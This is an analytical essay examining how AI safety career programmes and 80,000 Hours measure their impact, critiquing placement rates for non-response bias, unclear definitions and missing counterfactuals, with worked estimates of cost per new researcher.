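The staff member who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until shortly before the 2021–2022 review later explained that no single measure had been good enough for the organisation to treat as a business treats revenue, though it was natural to want one. DIPYs came closest, but they lagged by years and took hundreds of hours to prepare, and different people, or the same person at different times, often reached different ratings. Most came from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, whom interviewees might want to please. The case studies had to stay private, so outsiders could not check them, and they covered only a small part of the organisation's impact and none of its side effects.

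80,000 Hours therefore looked at several kinds of evidence together. These included the case studies, its own user survey, surveys by Open Philanthropy and of the wider effective altruism movement, data on how people used its services, and opinions of its published work. Using several sources guards against some of the errors in any one of them, but it also gives staff more room to decide which evidence to believe, whereas a single score at least lets an outsider see when the organisation has missed its target.

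Some effects only become visible long after an evaluation is finished. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give, and deeply regretted this after FTX collapsed in 2022. It also learned that, in a call before 2019, it had been too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person it advised published work to advance their career, and later regretted publishing it because it might contribute to dangerous technology.

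### What 80,000 Hours counts now

80,000 Hours now publishes separate figures for each service. The table gives the main ones from its review of 2023 to mid-2025 and its update for late 2025.

| Service | Measure | Recent figure | Evidence of 80,000 Hours' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, podcast and other content | Hours of engagement | 578,733 in 2024 | People used the material |
| One-to-one advice | Calls and their usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 1,317 calls in 2024, average rating 6.03 | The person advised gives the rating |
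| Job board | Known placements | 142 in 2024 | The person found the opening on the board |
| Headhunting | "Strong new leads" | 647 in late 2025 | A hiring manager contacted someone they had not been aware of |
| Headhunting | Placements | 15 in the first part of 2025 | The employer was not considering the person, who had not applied by another route |

The tables in the 2023 to mid-2025 review have no row for plan changes, which now appear as stories about individuals. 80,000 Hours kept that review short because it was not raising money, and warned that it was more positive than a fuller one would have been. It has since published shorter updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews*. It has also hired someone to lead strategic analysis full time, so its internal evaluation may well have improved. But the public figures now give donors less evidence of what 80,000 Hours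 caused than the 2018 review did, despite its faults.

Internal analysis has changed at least one large decision. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter list grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024, and the campaign's results met or exceeded expectations on average. Despite this growth, staff who examined the campaign's impact in spring 2025 decided that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people cheaply enough. They planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

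80,000 Hours now gets much of its evidence about the job board from employers. Its latest survey covered 91 organisations, about half of which did not give a usable answer. Among the rest, people who had come through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. This is more informative than a count of clicks, because employers have compared these applicants with others. But organisations that get good candidates from the board may have been more likely to reply, and a strong candidate who applied through the board might also have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

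The employers reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024, which 80,000 Hours described as "some quality dilution". Their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. Clicks on vacancies had more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but judging the board by clicks alone would have meant counting the extra weak applicants as progress.

80,000 Hours thinks its count of job-board placements may be too low by a factor of up to three, which would put the true number for 2024 at up to about 430. But even a more complete count could overstate the board's effect, because it would not show how many of those people needed the board to get a job.

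80,000 Hours applies its strictest test of attribution to headhunting. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements on which it had some effect. For the 15 in 2025, it checked that the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate and that the candidate had not applied by another route. These checks are good evidence that the search connected the employer with the candidate, but weaker evidence for 80,000 Hours' further claim that the job would probably have stayed empty, since the employer could have kept looking.

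Automation then made it easy to run more searches. The team completed 100 in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a previous record of 47. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and was putting more human work back into them. The number of searches still grew. In August 2026, De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter and had "helped place" more than 40 people since 2025. That phrase is looser than the test for the 15 earlier cases, so the two figures do not show how fast placements have grown. De Santis also said that about half the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the team's database of over 16,000 candidates.

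80,000 Hours has also changed what it wants placements to achieve. In July 2026, its job board manager announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. It still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly because people can build skills in them that they might later use in work on AI. The number of placements can therefore still include people who take a first job at a global health charity.

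## What do published placement rates measure?

80,000 Hours now uses a different measure for each of its services, but many courses and fellowships still advertise a single placement rate. MATS gave a rate of about 80% when it invited applications for summer 2026. LASR Labs, a small research fellowship, gives 90% in its recruitment posts. Talos, a governance fellowship that concentrates on finding people jobs, gives 70% in an appeal for donations, and BlueDot Impact gives 25%. These rates count different outcomes at different times, so ranking the four by them would mean very little.

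The best-documented rate is an older one. In September 2024, MATS reported on a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were working in AI safety.

| Programme | Rate | What it counts | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% | A job or internship in AI alignment or control, or independent alignment research | 72 survey respondents |
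| MATS, 2026 | About 80% | Working "directly in AI safety/security" | Alumni of a programme with 446 fellows to date |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | Alumni of cohorts of 12 to 16 |
| Talos | 70% | Placement | 58 of 83 alumni |
| BlueDot | 25% | Landing an "impactful" role within six months | Graduates, with no number given |

### Who counts as working in AI safety?

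The 78% combines two groups. About 49% of respondents said they were working or interning on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). The other 29% were doing alignment research independently. For a donor who thinks of a placement as a job, the closer figure is 49%, though that includes interns.

The survey's category for independent researchers can include both people with funding and a clear plan and people who do independent research while failing to find a job. There is a case for counting the first group. One respondent had about ten project ideas and meant to begin with those that built on other people's work. Another had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

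Another part of the survey gives a lower figure for jobs. Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. At most 25 people, or 35% of respondents, had therefore accepted an offer, while about 35 people said they had a safety job or internship. The two figures can both be right, because people also start organisations or return to jobs they already had. But the 78% figure does not mean that safety organisations hired 78% of alumni.

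Respondents classified themselves, and some of their descriptions would be hard for anyone to classify. One was a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research begun at MATS. Another was on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A third was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. An evaluator might count all three or none, depending on how strict they were.

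Alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies generally chose the alignment category, and some also chose "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Some people in the field think that much of what is called alignment research helps companies build stronger systems without solving the harder problems. They would want to exclude some of these alumni from the numerator, but can't unless the programme publishes employers and roles alongside the rate.

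In 2024 MATS asked about "alignment/control", but by 2026 it was advertising a rate for "safety/security", which sounds broader. Because the wording changed, the two nearly identical figures do not show that the rate held steady. BlueDot has published no definition of an "impactful" role, and because it also teaches biosecurity, the term may well cover jobs outside AI.

With so few respondents, small decisions about whom to include can change a percentage a lot. MATS at first reported that 7% of respondents were working on capabilities, and listed five people. It then published a correction, with its reasons, that excluded two people who had not completed the programme in the period the report covered and two who had answered too late for the statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%, so the share fell by four-fifths because of whom MATS counted, not because anyone changed jobs. Adding the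 two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS fairly argued that this would distort the result because several other alumni had also answered late.

### Out of how many, and after how long?

Some claims give a number of placements but no denominator. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that their university group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles that year. Fifteen would be half of a group of 30 but 5% of a group of 300. They also call the year an outlier, so it's a poor guide to a typical year.

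When a published placement figure has a denominator, it may leave out people who dropped out. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates were working roughly full-time on AI safety in a 2024 follow-up. It gives this as 37% of the cohort, which implies a cohort of about 330. Elsewhere, BlueDot says its first AI safety course, also in 2022, had 400 participants. If that was the same course and the other 70 did not finish, the rate among everyone who started was about 31%. A student who is sure of finishing may care more about the 37%, but the rate among everyone who started is more useful to donors because they also fund the people who drop out.

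The 37% also describes people about two years after their course, whereas BlueDot's 25% covers only the first six months. Students may need to finish a degree first, and many others will try a fellowship before they apply for jobs. Because the deadline and the definition of success have both changed, the lower figure doesn't show whether BlueDot's courses have got worse.

LASR Labs counts alumni who have "gone on to work" in AI safety, with no time limit, so someone who took a six-month contract and then left for a bank would still count. MATS reports what alumni do now, so it would not count the same person. For any fixed group of alumni, the share who have ever worked in the field can never fall, so a programme that uses LASR's measure can look better over time even if most of its alumni eventually leave.

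MATS's 2024 survey mixed people who had left the programme less than a year earlier with people who had left about two years earlier. A newer analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, separates alumni by cohort. It uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 and matches 106 of the 123 respondents to cohorts with application data. Of the 20 respondents from the three earliest of those cohorts, 17 had published something since MATS and 18 had received funding. Of the 33 from the two latest, 12 had published and 7 had received funding.

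Most of that gap is probably because papers and grants take a long time. Some of it may come from who answers the surveys, since alumni who still respond after two years are more likely to have stayed in research. Either way, a programme that is growing quickly will have a high proportion of recent alumni, which lowers its overall publication rate even if each cohort does as well as the one before.

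The same analysis has more up-to-date employment figures, but they are inconsistent. When its cohorts are combined, 95% of respondents are listed at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. These categories can overlap, since someone on a safety team at Anthropic might belong in both. But the written takeaways give 50–80% or more at AI safety non-profits and companies, and the table lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a frontier lab, which is very hard to believe. This looks like a mistake in coding the answers, and I wouldn't quote any of these figures as MATS's placement rate. The analysis also treats a missing answer as a "no", so someone who skipped the funding question is counted as having received no funding.

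### The 84 people who did not answer

The 72 respondents to the 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 156 alumni in all and 84 of them did not answer. What we want to know is the share of all 156 who were working in AI safety. Call the share among the silent alumni *q*. Then

true share = (0.46 × 0.78) + (0.54 × *q*) ≈ 0.36 + 0.54*q*

The true share was 36% if none of the silent alumni were in AI safety and 90% if all of them were. The table shows two cases in between, as well as the shares when only jobs and internships count.

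| The 84 silent alumni were... | Including independent research | Jobs and internships only |
|---|---|---|
| never in AI safety | 36% | 22% |
| half as likely as respondents to be | 57% | 36% |
| as likely as respondents to be | 78% | 49% |
| all in AI safety | 90% | 76% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the published 78% depends on the third row, and the survey provides no evidence for choosing that row over the second. The ordinary margin of error for 72 respondents out of 156 is about seven points either way, but it does not help because it assumes a random sample, whereas these people chose whether to respond.

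Alumni who answer surveys probably have better career outcomes than those who don't. People who like their jobs at safety organisations still have colleagues from the programme and are happy to credit it, while people who have left the field have less to report, less reason to help MATS, and may no longer read the email address it has for them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes its own 2025 sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends reading the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact. It gives no response rate, but 123 respondents would be about 28% of the 446 fellows MATS had had by the time it advertised the summer 2026 programme.

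The figures for capabilities work may also reflect this bias. In the 2024 survey, about 35 respondents had safety jobs or internships for every one working on capabilities. Someone at MATS later gave the ratio as 8 to 1, based on career data that follow alumni over time. Non-response need not explain the whole gap, because the later data may include newer cohorts, which might differ. But we would expect a gap in this direction if alumni who went into capabilities were less keen to answer a survey from an AI safety programme.

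The survey could also understate the share of alumni in the field, because the most successful may be too busy to answer and those still looking for work have a reason to keep in touch (39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations). My best guess is that the true share was between 57% and 78%, which assumes that alumni who didn't respond were between half as likely and just as likely as respondents to be in the field.

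The obvious remedy is to look up the missing people. MATS said in 2024 that it was doing this, since where alumni work is usually public, and that it would share the results separately. If staff could trace all but ten of the 84, the gap between the worst and best cases would shrink from 54 percentage points to about six. Programmes can also try to prevent the problem by asking participants to commit to follow-up surveys when they join, as ML4Good does for its bootcamps, though it does not make them sign a contract.

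### Looking people up on LinkedIn

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* (Clay, 2026) bases its placement rate on LinkedIn profiles rather than a survey. It covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, and the largest groups came from MATS (218), GovAI (118) and ERA (84). Clay found that around 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He published the results on 2 January 2026, although one later account dates them to 2024.

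This method doesn't use a survey, so it avoids one kind of non-response. But it can only find alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimates that between a third and a half do. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if half of alumni mention it, or from 27% to 93% if a third do.

One reader compared Clay's 218 MATS profiles with the 446 fellows that MATS claimed, and suggested two groups who might be missing. People who have left AI safety may no longer think the fellowship worth listing, and some senior researchers may have removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought those who had left were the larger group, in which case Clay's 80% is too high. Some profiles also belong to people who were still on a fellowship. If Clay counted them as working in AI safety, that raised the figure further, since all fellows are in the field during the programme.

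Clay used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who was in AI safety. When a reader surprised by the high percentage asked how he had defined it, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He had done this part quickly and asked people to treat the result as a rough indication. Two people could quickly check how much the missing definition matters by classifying the same 50 profiles separately and counting how often they disagree.

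Clay was encouraged that his average matched MATS's, but the match is weaker support than it looks. Both methods are more likely to catch people who still identify with the field, since those people are more likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn and to answer its alumni survey.

Clay's data do allow breakdowns that a headline rate doesn't show. When asked how many fellows worked at frontier labs, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. This figure is also rough, but readers who object to such jobs can subtract it from the headline rate. The profiles could also show how many alumni are still in the field one, two or three years after a fellowship. Clay lists this as an open question, and answering it would clear up much of the confusion over timing. About a fifth of the people in the data attended more than one fellowship, so several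 programmes may be counting the same person as a success. Clay offers the data to researchers on request.

### What 17 programmes publish

In 2026 a professional evaluator audited what 17 AI safety programmes publish about their results. The evaluator was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, which included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, LASR Labs, Talos and AI Safety Camp. They used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

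Two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and two put caveats about their methods next to the headline figure. One published a full cost per outcome, including overheads. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, and a programme that chooses them afterwards can pick whichever definition or deadline gives the best rate. None had published a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, so none of the rates can show what would have happened without the programme. Several programmes, which the evaluator did not name, also gave different placement figures on different pages. The evaluator attributed the differences to evidence being updated.

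LASR Labs reported the highest rate, 90%, with little supporting evidence. Neither LASR Labs nor Talos had published an impact report, although Talos gave the numbers behind its 70%. MATS and ARENA had both published reports that set out the limitations of their figures. LASR Labs may place a larger share of its participants because it accepts so few. But in a cohort of 14, each person changes the rate by about seven percentage points, and without a count of alumni, readers can't tell whether the 90% describes one good cohort or several years of them.

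The evaluator also thought that programmes with more money tended to share fewer details. BlueDot had raised $35 million and published its 25% figure with no definition, denominator or method. Kairos had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. AI Safety Camp, which runs on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin wrote that assessment for Arb Research and disclosed that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp with friends in its community.

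I'm not convinced that there is a general pattern. MATS is among the best-funded programmes on the list and has published more than most, including its response rate. One of its leaders offered a simpler explanation for AI Safety Camp, saying that it had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence, while better-funded programmes had little reason to commission any. If that is right, donors are partly responsible, because they could ask for the denominator of a placement rate before they fund a programme.

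The audit covers only what programmes make public, and some programmes or their funders know more. According to the same person at MATS, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. These may be better than anything an outsider could produce, but applicants, smaller donors and rival programmes can't learn from or check them. Several people who commented on the audit asked Coefficient Giving to release such work.

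The audit led to the publication of one impact assessment. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, had already used the assessment in a funding application and published it soon after the audit appeared. ML4Good says the assessment gives a response rate, tries to estimate results for people who did not respond, and includes a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed its alumni, though not before the bootcamps took place. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

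MATS said it was working on an updated impact analysis. Coefficient Giving was considering a project to set clearer standards for how the programmes it funds track their outcomes. Even a short standard would help. For example, each programme could report what share of all the people who started it had a paid AI safety job 18 months after it ended, along with how many people it couldn't trace.

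## Would the people counted have entered the field anyway?

A placement rate with a clear definition and no missing alumni would still not measure what a programme did. A programme's effect on a participant is the chance that the person enters the field with it minus the chance that they enter without it:

effect = *P*(enters with the programme) − *P*(enters without it)

A placement rate estimates how likely participants are to enter the field after a programme, but not how likely they were to enter without it. Suppose a selective fellowship admits 100 people who each have an 85% chance of ending up in AI safety anyway, and raises that chance to 90%. It can advertise a 90% placement rate, but it has added only five people to the field. An open course that raises the chance from 5% to 25% for 100 people can advertise only 25%, but it has added 20. The fellowship's rate is higher because of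 whom it admits, not what it does for them, which is known as a selection effect. LASR Labs and BlueDot advertise 90% and 25% respectively, but the other numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

MATS is aware of the problem, and its advertisement for an *Impact Analyst* asks for someone who can avoid confusing absolute with counterfactual impact. Placement may still be a useful clue to counterfactual impact. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American job-training programmes that placed more people in their target sector also raised earnings most, though showing this required an estimate of what participants would otherwise have earned.

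Programmes also tend not to distinguish between three claims about their alumni: that without the programme a person would never have entered the field, would have entered later (a speed-up), or would now be doing worse work. A placement rate counts the person once in each case, but the amount of work added differs. If someone does ten years of research, a programme that caused them to enter the field added ten years of work. A programme that brought their entry forward by six months added half a year, and one that made them 10% more productive throughout added the equivalent of one year.

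### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has published more than most programmes about what its students were doing before they enrolled. In May 2024, it reported that the share of people from its 2022 alignment course working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. The course received 450 applications, offered 342 places and cost about £440 per student.

BlueDot Impact took its baseline from application forms, which asked about experience and career plans. To get the later figure of 123 alumni in AI safety, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. The denominator is everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out.

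| Position when they applied | Later working on AI safety | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on it | 18 | 5% |
| Wanted to, with tentative plans | 85 | 25% |
| No stated interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |
| Total | 123 | 36% (BlueDot gives 37%) |

The 37% figure is clearly too high an estimate of the course's effect. The 18 people who already worked in the field did not enter it because of the course, and without them the figure falls to 31%. Before the course began, most of the rest had told BlueDot that they wanted a career in the field. Some of them would have found another course or a job without help, particularly in two years when the field was growing quickly and ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation.

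The remaining 20 had planned another career or had made no plans. BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in AI safety without the course, based on their earlier plans and survey answers, but in its summary it credits the course with all 20. These people had all applied for a course on AI alignment, so they were probably already curious about the subject, and one or two might have entered the field without it.

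Still, 6% is probably too low for the course as a whole, because it assumes that all 85 people with tentative plans would have succeeded without it. Plenty of people intend to change career and never do. If *r* is the share of the 85 who would have been in the field by early 2024 anyway, and BlueDot is right about the 20, then

additional entrants = 20 + 85 × (1 − *r*)

The table shows how much depends on *r*. The costs come from multiplying £440 by 342.

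| Share of the 85 who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Share of the 342 | Cost per additional entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| 80% | 37 | 11% | £4,100 |
| 50% | about 63 | 18% | £2,400 |
| 0% | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |

A plausible guess is that *r* is between 50% and 80%, which would make the effect between 11 and 18 percentage points. Even the cost in the most pessimistic row is low if the new entrants are any good. But a donor comparing BlueDot with another programme could be wrong by a factor of five.

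BlueDot could narrow the range with data it already holds. It has published the earlier plans of the people who ended up in AI safety, but not those of the 219 who did not. With both, readers could calculate what share of the students who wanted a career in AI safety got one, and compare it with the share among rejected applicants with similar plans.

BlueDot itself claims only that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, and it does not say how many months sooner. If the average was six months, the course added about 42 years of their work to the field. If the 20 new entrants stay for ten years each, they will add 200 years. On those assumptions, these 20 account for most of the benefit, even though they make up less than a fifth of the people in the headline 37%.

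### What MATS alumni said they would have done

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS did not exist. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%). Another 13% said they would have done independent alignment research with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

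If nobody gave two answers, 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter even without MATS. MATS's placement rate includes independent research, so those fellows would have counted as placed anyway. The 41-point gap between this 37% and the 78% of earlier alumni whom MATS found working in AI safety doesn't measure the program's effect, because the two figures describe different cohorts and the 37% covers only one winter. Without MATS, a student who would have spent that winter in class could easily have joined a safety team after graduating, while someone researching alone might have run out of money and given up.

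MATS asked fellows this question before they had benefited from the programme, so gratitude should have had little influence on their answers. Most of MATS's other evidence comes from the 2024 alumni survey, which fewer than half of alumni answered.

In that survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. The evaluator who audited 17 programmes thought this was possibly the audit's most significant finding, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS might then be measuring how well it selects participants and reporting that as the programme's effect.

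The argument is reasonable, but the answers support it less than they seem to. MATS asked whether people would have come unpaid, but it also offered mentors, an office, housing and food. Someone might accept those terms because they had no other way to get a mentor. In an earlier survey, alumni who named a low figure mentioned savings, other funding or a job to return to. They were also answering with hindsight, and the survey could not reach people who never applied because they couldn't afford to. MATS used that earlier survey to cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it admit about 18 more fellows. That was sensible, because the answers are useful for setting a stipend, but they are much less useful for estimating what would have happened without the programme.

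#### Publications

MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is separate from the 78% for employment. Only 68% of the 72 respondents, or about 49 people, had published anything during or since the programme. Since 78% of all 72 would be about 56 people, more than had published, the figure must refer to 78% of the 49, or about 38 people.

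MATS does not report how many of the 38 chose "possibly" and how many chose "probably". If they meant, on average, a 20% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, then about eight of them owe it to MATS, compared with about 30 if they meant an 80% chance.

Even a definite answer would apply to a publication, not a career. A paper that a fellow wrote with a MATS mentor on the mentor's topic could hardly have existed without MATS, but the fellow might have written a different paper elsewhere. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, and people can post there without a fellowship.

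On timing, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the work "much higher" in quality. Respondents could apparently tick several answers for the same outcome. The founder of PRISM Eval, a new organisation, reported that possibly no version of it would have existed without MATS, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months and made it much higher in quality. Someone unsure could reasonably give all three answers, but an evaluator who added up the categories would count the same benefit more than once.

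#### Organisations that might not exist

The most striking claims in the survey come from founders. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, found the question very hard to answer. He thought something like his research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but guessed that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

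Hobbhahn claims that MATS caused something and Hoogland that it sped something up, so the two should not be added together. Founders can judge this better than most alumni, since they know how they met their colleagues and when the idea took shape. But if Apollo had never existed, its founders and staff might well have worked on AI safety elsewhere. MATS's contribution would be the difference between what Apollo has achieved and what those people would otherwise have done. That could still be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, but a placement rate would not show it, because it counts the founder of a research organisation as one person.

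#### When the effect is negative

MATS asked alumni whether it had harmed them, and many said no. One thought they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and put the chance that the change was for the better below 70%. Another had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and might have become a better engineer by staying. A third felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though they did not think this was entirely MATS's fault. The programme may have lowered that person's chance of entering the field, but a placement rate would show only that they were not placed.

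#### Better researchers or better applications?

In the 2024 survey, 49% of alumni who had got past a first interview said MATS had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. In the 2025 survey covered by *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The written conclusions rank connections and validation above skill, which is true only if the last three answers are combined.

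Of these, only better skills directly support the claim that alumni do better work. A résumé line or a reference helps someone get a job, and whether the field gains from that depends on who would have been hired instead.

Nearly all this evidence consists of people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise. When Ajeya Cotra questioned some of the people behind 80,000 Hours' top cases in more detail, several gave 80,000 Hours less credit than it had claimed. Nobody has published a similar check on MATS alumni, so there is no way to know whether their answers are any more reliable.

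### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Holton and Yagudin tried to count only the researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The analysis covered 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all took place online and were long enough ago for results to show. It found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that grew out of it. Eight of them (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed direction.

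Twenty-four people replied to a survey of participants from all the camps. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, while eight said it had given them a nudge but they were already heading there. The four are 16.7% of those who replied. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

Arb Research trusted the 7.9% figure most and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The organisers had proposed budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb Research assumed 100 participants. The table shows the resulting cost per new researcher. Arb Research calculated the rows for 5% and 10%, and the outer rows apply the same calculation to its lowest and highest rates.

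| Share who became new researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Arb Research calculated four results, ranging from $6,000 to $60,000, and the assessment's summary gives the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000. Arb also estimated from the grants of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent researchers, that a year of training for one person cost about $53,000. The camp compares well with that, though the two kinds of spending often help people at different stages.

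This is much better evidence than a placement rate. Looking people up avoids relying on the few who answer a survey, and the assessment excludes some people whom a placement rate would count as successes. One was a Google software engineer who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control far more capable AI. Arb Research thought the camp had probably played only a small part in that move.

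Even so, we don't know whether the eight remaining people would have entered the field without the camp. Arb Research warns that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing afterwards may not have needed it. Its filter removes people with previous research experience, but a mathematics student who had decided on an alignment career a year before the camp and had not yet published anything would pass. Students and young researchers also tend to publish their first papers around this age, whatever courses they take. The number of new entrants could also be higher than eight, because counting only publications misses people who became engineers or policy staff.

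People who are interested in the field don't always act on that interest. In the comments on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, one former participant said the camp had mainly given them encouragement and made them less uncertain about whether to go ahead, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed this. If so, the camp could make a difference even for people who were already interested. Holton, who did most of the investigation, had expected virtually everyone to be on a path into the field already and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their careers to the camp.

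The cost per new researcher also treats every researcher as equally valuable. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead models research years, adjusting for quality and counting only those that would not have happened otherwise. In the same comments, one of the camp assessment's authors first assumed that each new researcher would supply ten such years at a cost of $30,000, or about 333 years per million dollars. A reader objected that this was far too optimistic. With a discount of 20% a year for later work, and with only half the new people becoming research scientists, the estimate fell to about 75. A three-year delay before they entered the field would halve it again, leaving it about nine-tenths below the first estimate for the same number of people.

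### Is speeding people up enough?

Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS and now its chief executive, said in reply to the camp assessment that MATS emphasizes acceleration more than conversion. He argued that it takes a long time to produce a researcher, that many people drop out along the way, and that beginners often need something like an apprenticeship but there are few good mentors. Without MATS, he said, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answers their emails. In 2026 he repeated that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not aim only for hires that would never have happened otherwise.

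Helping people start sooner is a coherent aim, and it answers the complaint that MATS admits people who would have entered the field anyway. Its value depends on how soon the work has to be done. If a researcher will do ten equally useful years of work, bringing the start forward by a year is worth a tenth as much as causing the whole career. At a 20% annual discount, it is worth a fifth. Kidd expects AI that matches human abilities within a few years. If only the next three years of research count, a one-year speed-up is worth a third of a new entrant, and a programme that reliably gained a year for 60 people would do a great deal of good.

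Showing that a program helped people enter the field sooner requires different evidence from a placement rate, because people who would have entered anyway eventually catch up. Suppose MATS could follow 100 fellows and 100 people just like them who never attended. The figures below are invented.

| Time since the programme began | Fellows in AI safety | Similar people in AI safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
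| 6 months | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 1 year | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 2 years | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 3 years | 80% | 80% | none |

The programme gave the field between four and five extra months of work per fellow, which is the gap between the two groups added up over the three years. A survey at six months would suggest that it had created 30 careers, and a survey at three years would suggest that it had achieved nothing. MATS can't work out the extra months from an 80% placement rate, which is compatible with fellows entering the field two years sooner or no sooner at all. It would need to know when each fellow started their first safety job, and the same for people who did not attend.

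When a critic asked about MATS's counterfactual impact in 2026, Kidd cited the 2024 survey. It reported modest effects on how soon participants published. If the 10% who reported a speed-up of more than six months had each gained a full year, and the 14% had each gained six months, the average over everyone who answered that question would be about two months. This could understate the benefit, because people who thought their publication would never have happened had less reason to report a speed-up. Either way, the figures concern publications, not first jobs, and are weak evidence that the programme achieves its main aim.

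Kidd also argued that the best applicants would presumably go somewhere better if they could, since MATS pays less and has less prestige than a permanent job at a leading safety organisation. This is good evidence that fellows prefer MATS to their other options at the time, but not of how much they benefit. The alternative might be three more months of job applications, or three years in an unrelated job. Taking a place can also delay someone who would have found a safety job within a month, because the fellowship lasts ten weeks, although they do some research in the meantime.

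ARENA has tried to estimate how much time it saves participants. It reported that participants in its fifth bootcamp, which lasted four weeks, thought they would have needed 9.3 weeks on average to learn all the material alone. If so, the bootcamp saved them more than five weeks on average. But some of them might not have needed all the material. Someone who needed only half would have spent about 4.7 weeks learning it alone, so the bootcamp would have saved them less than a week.

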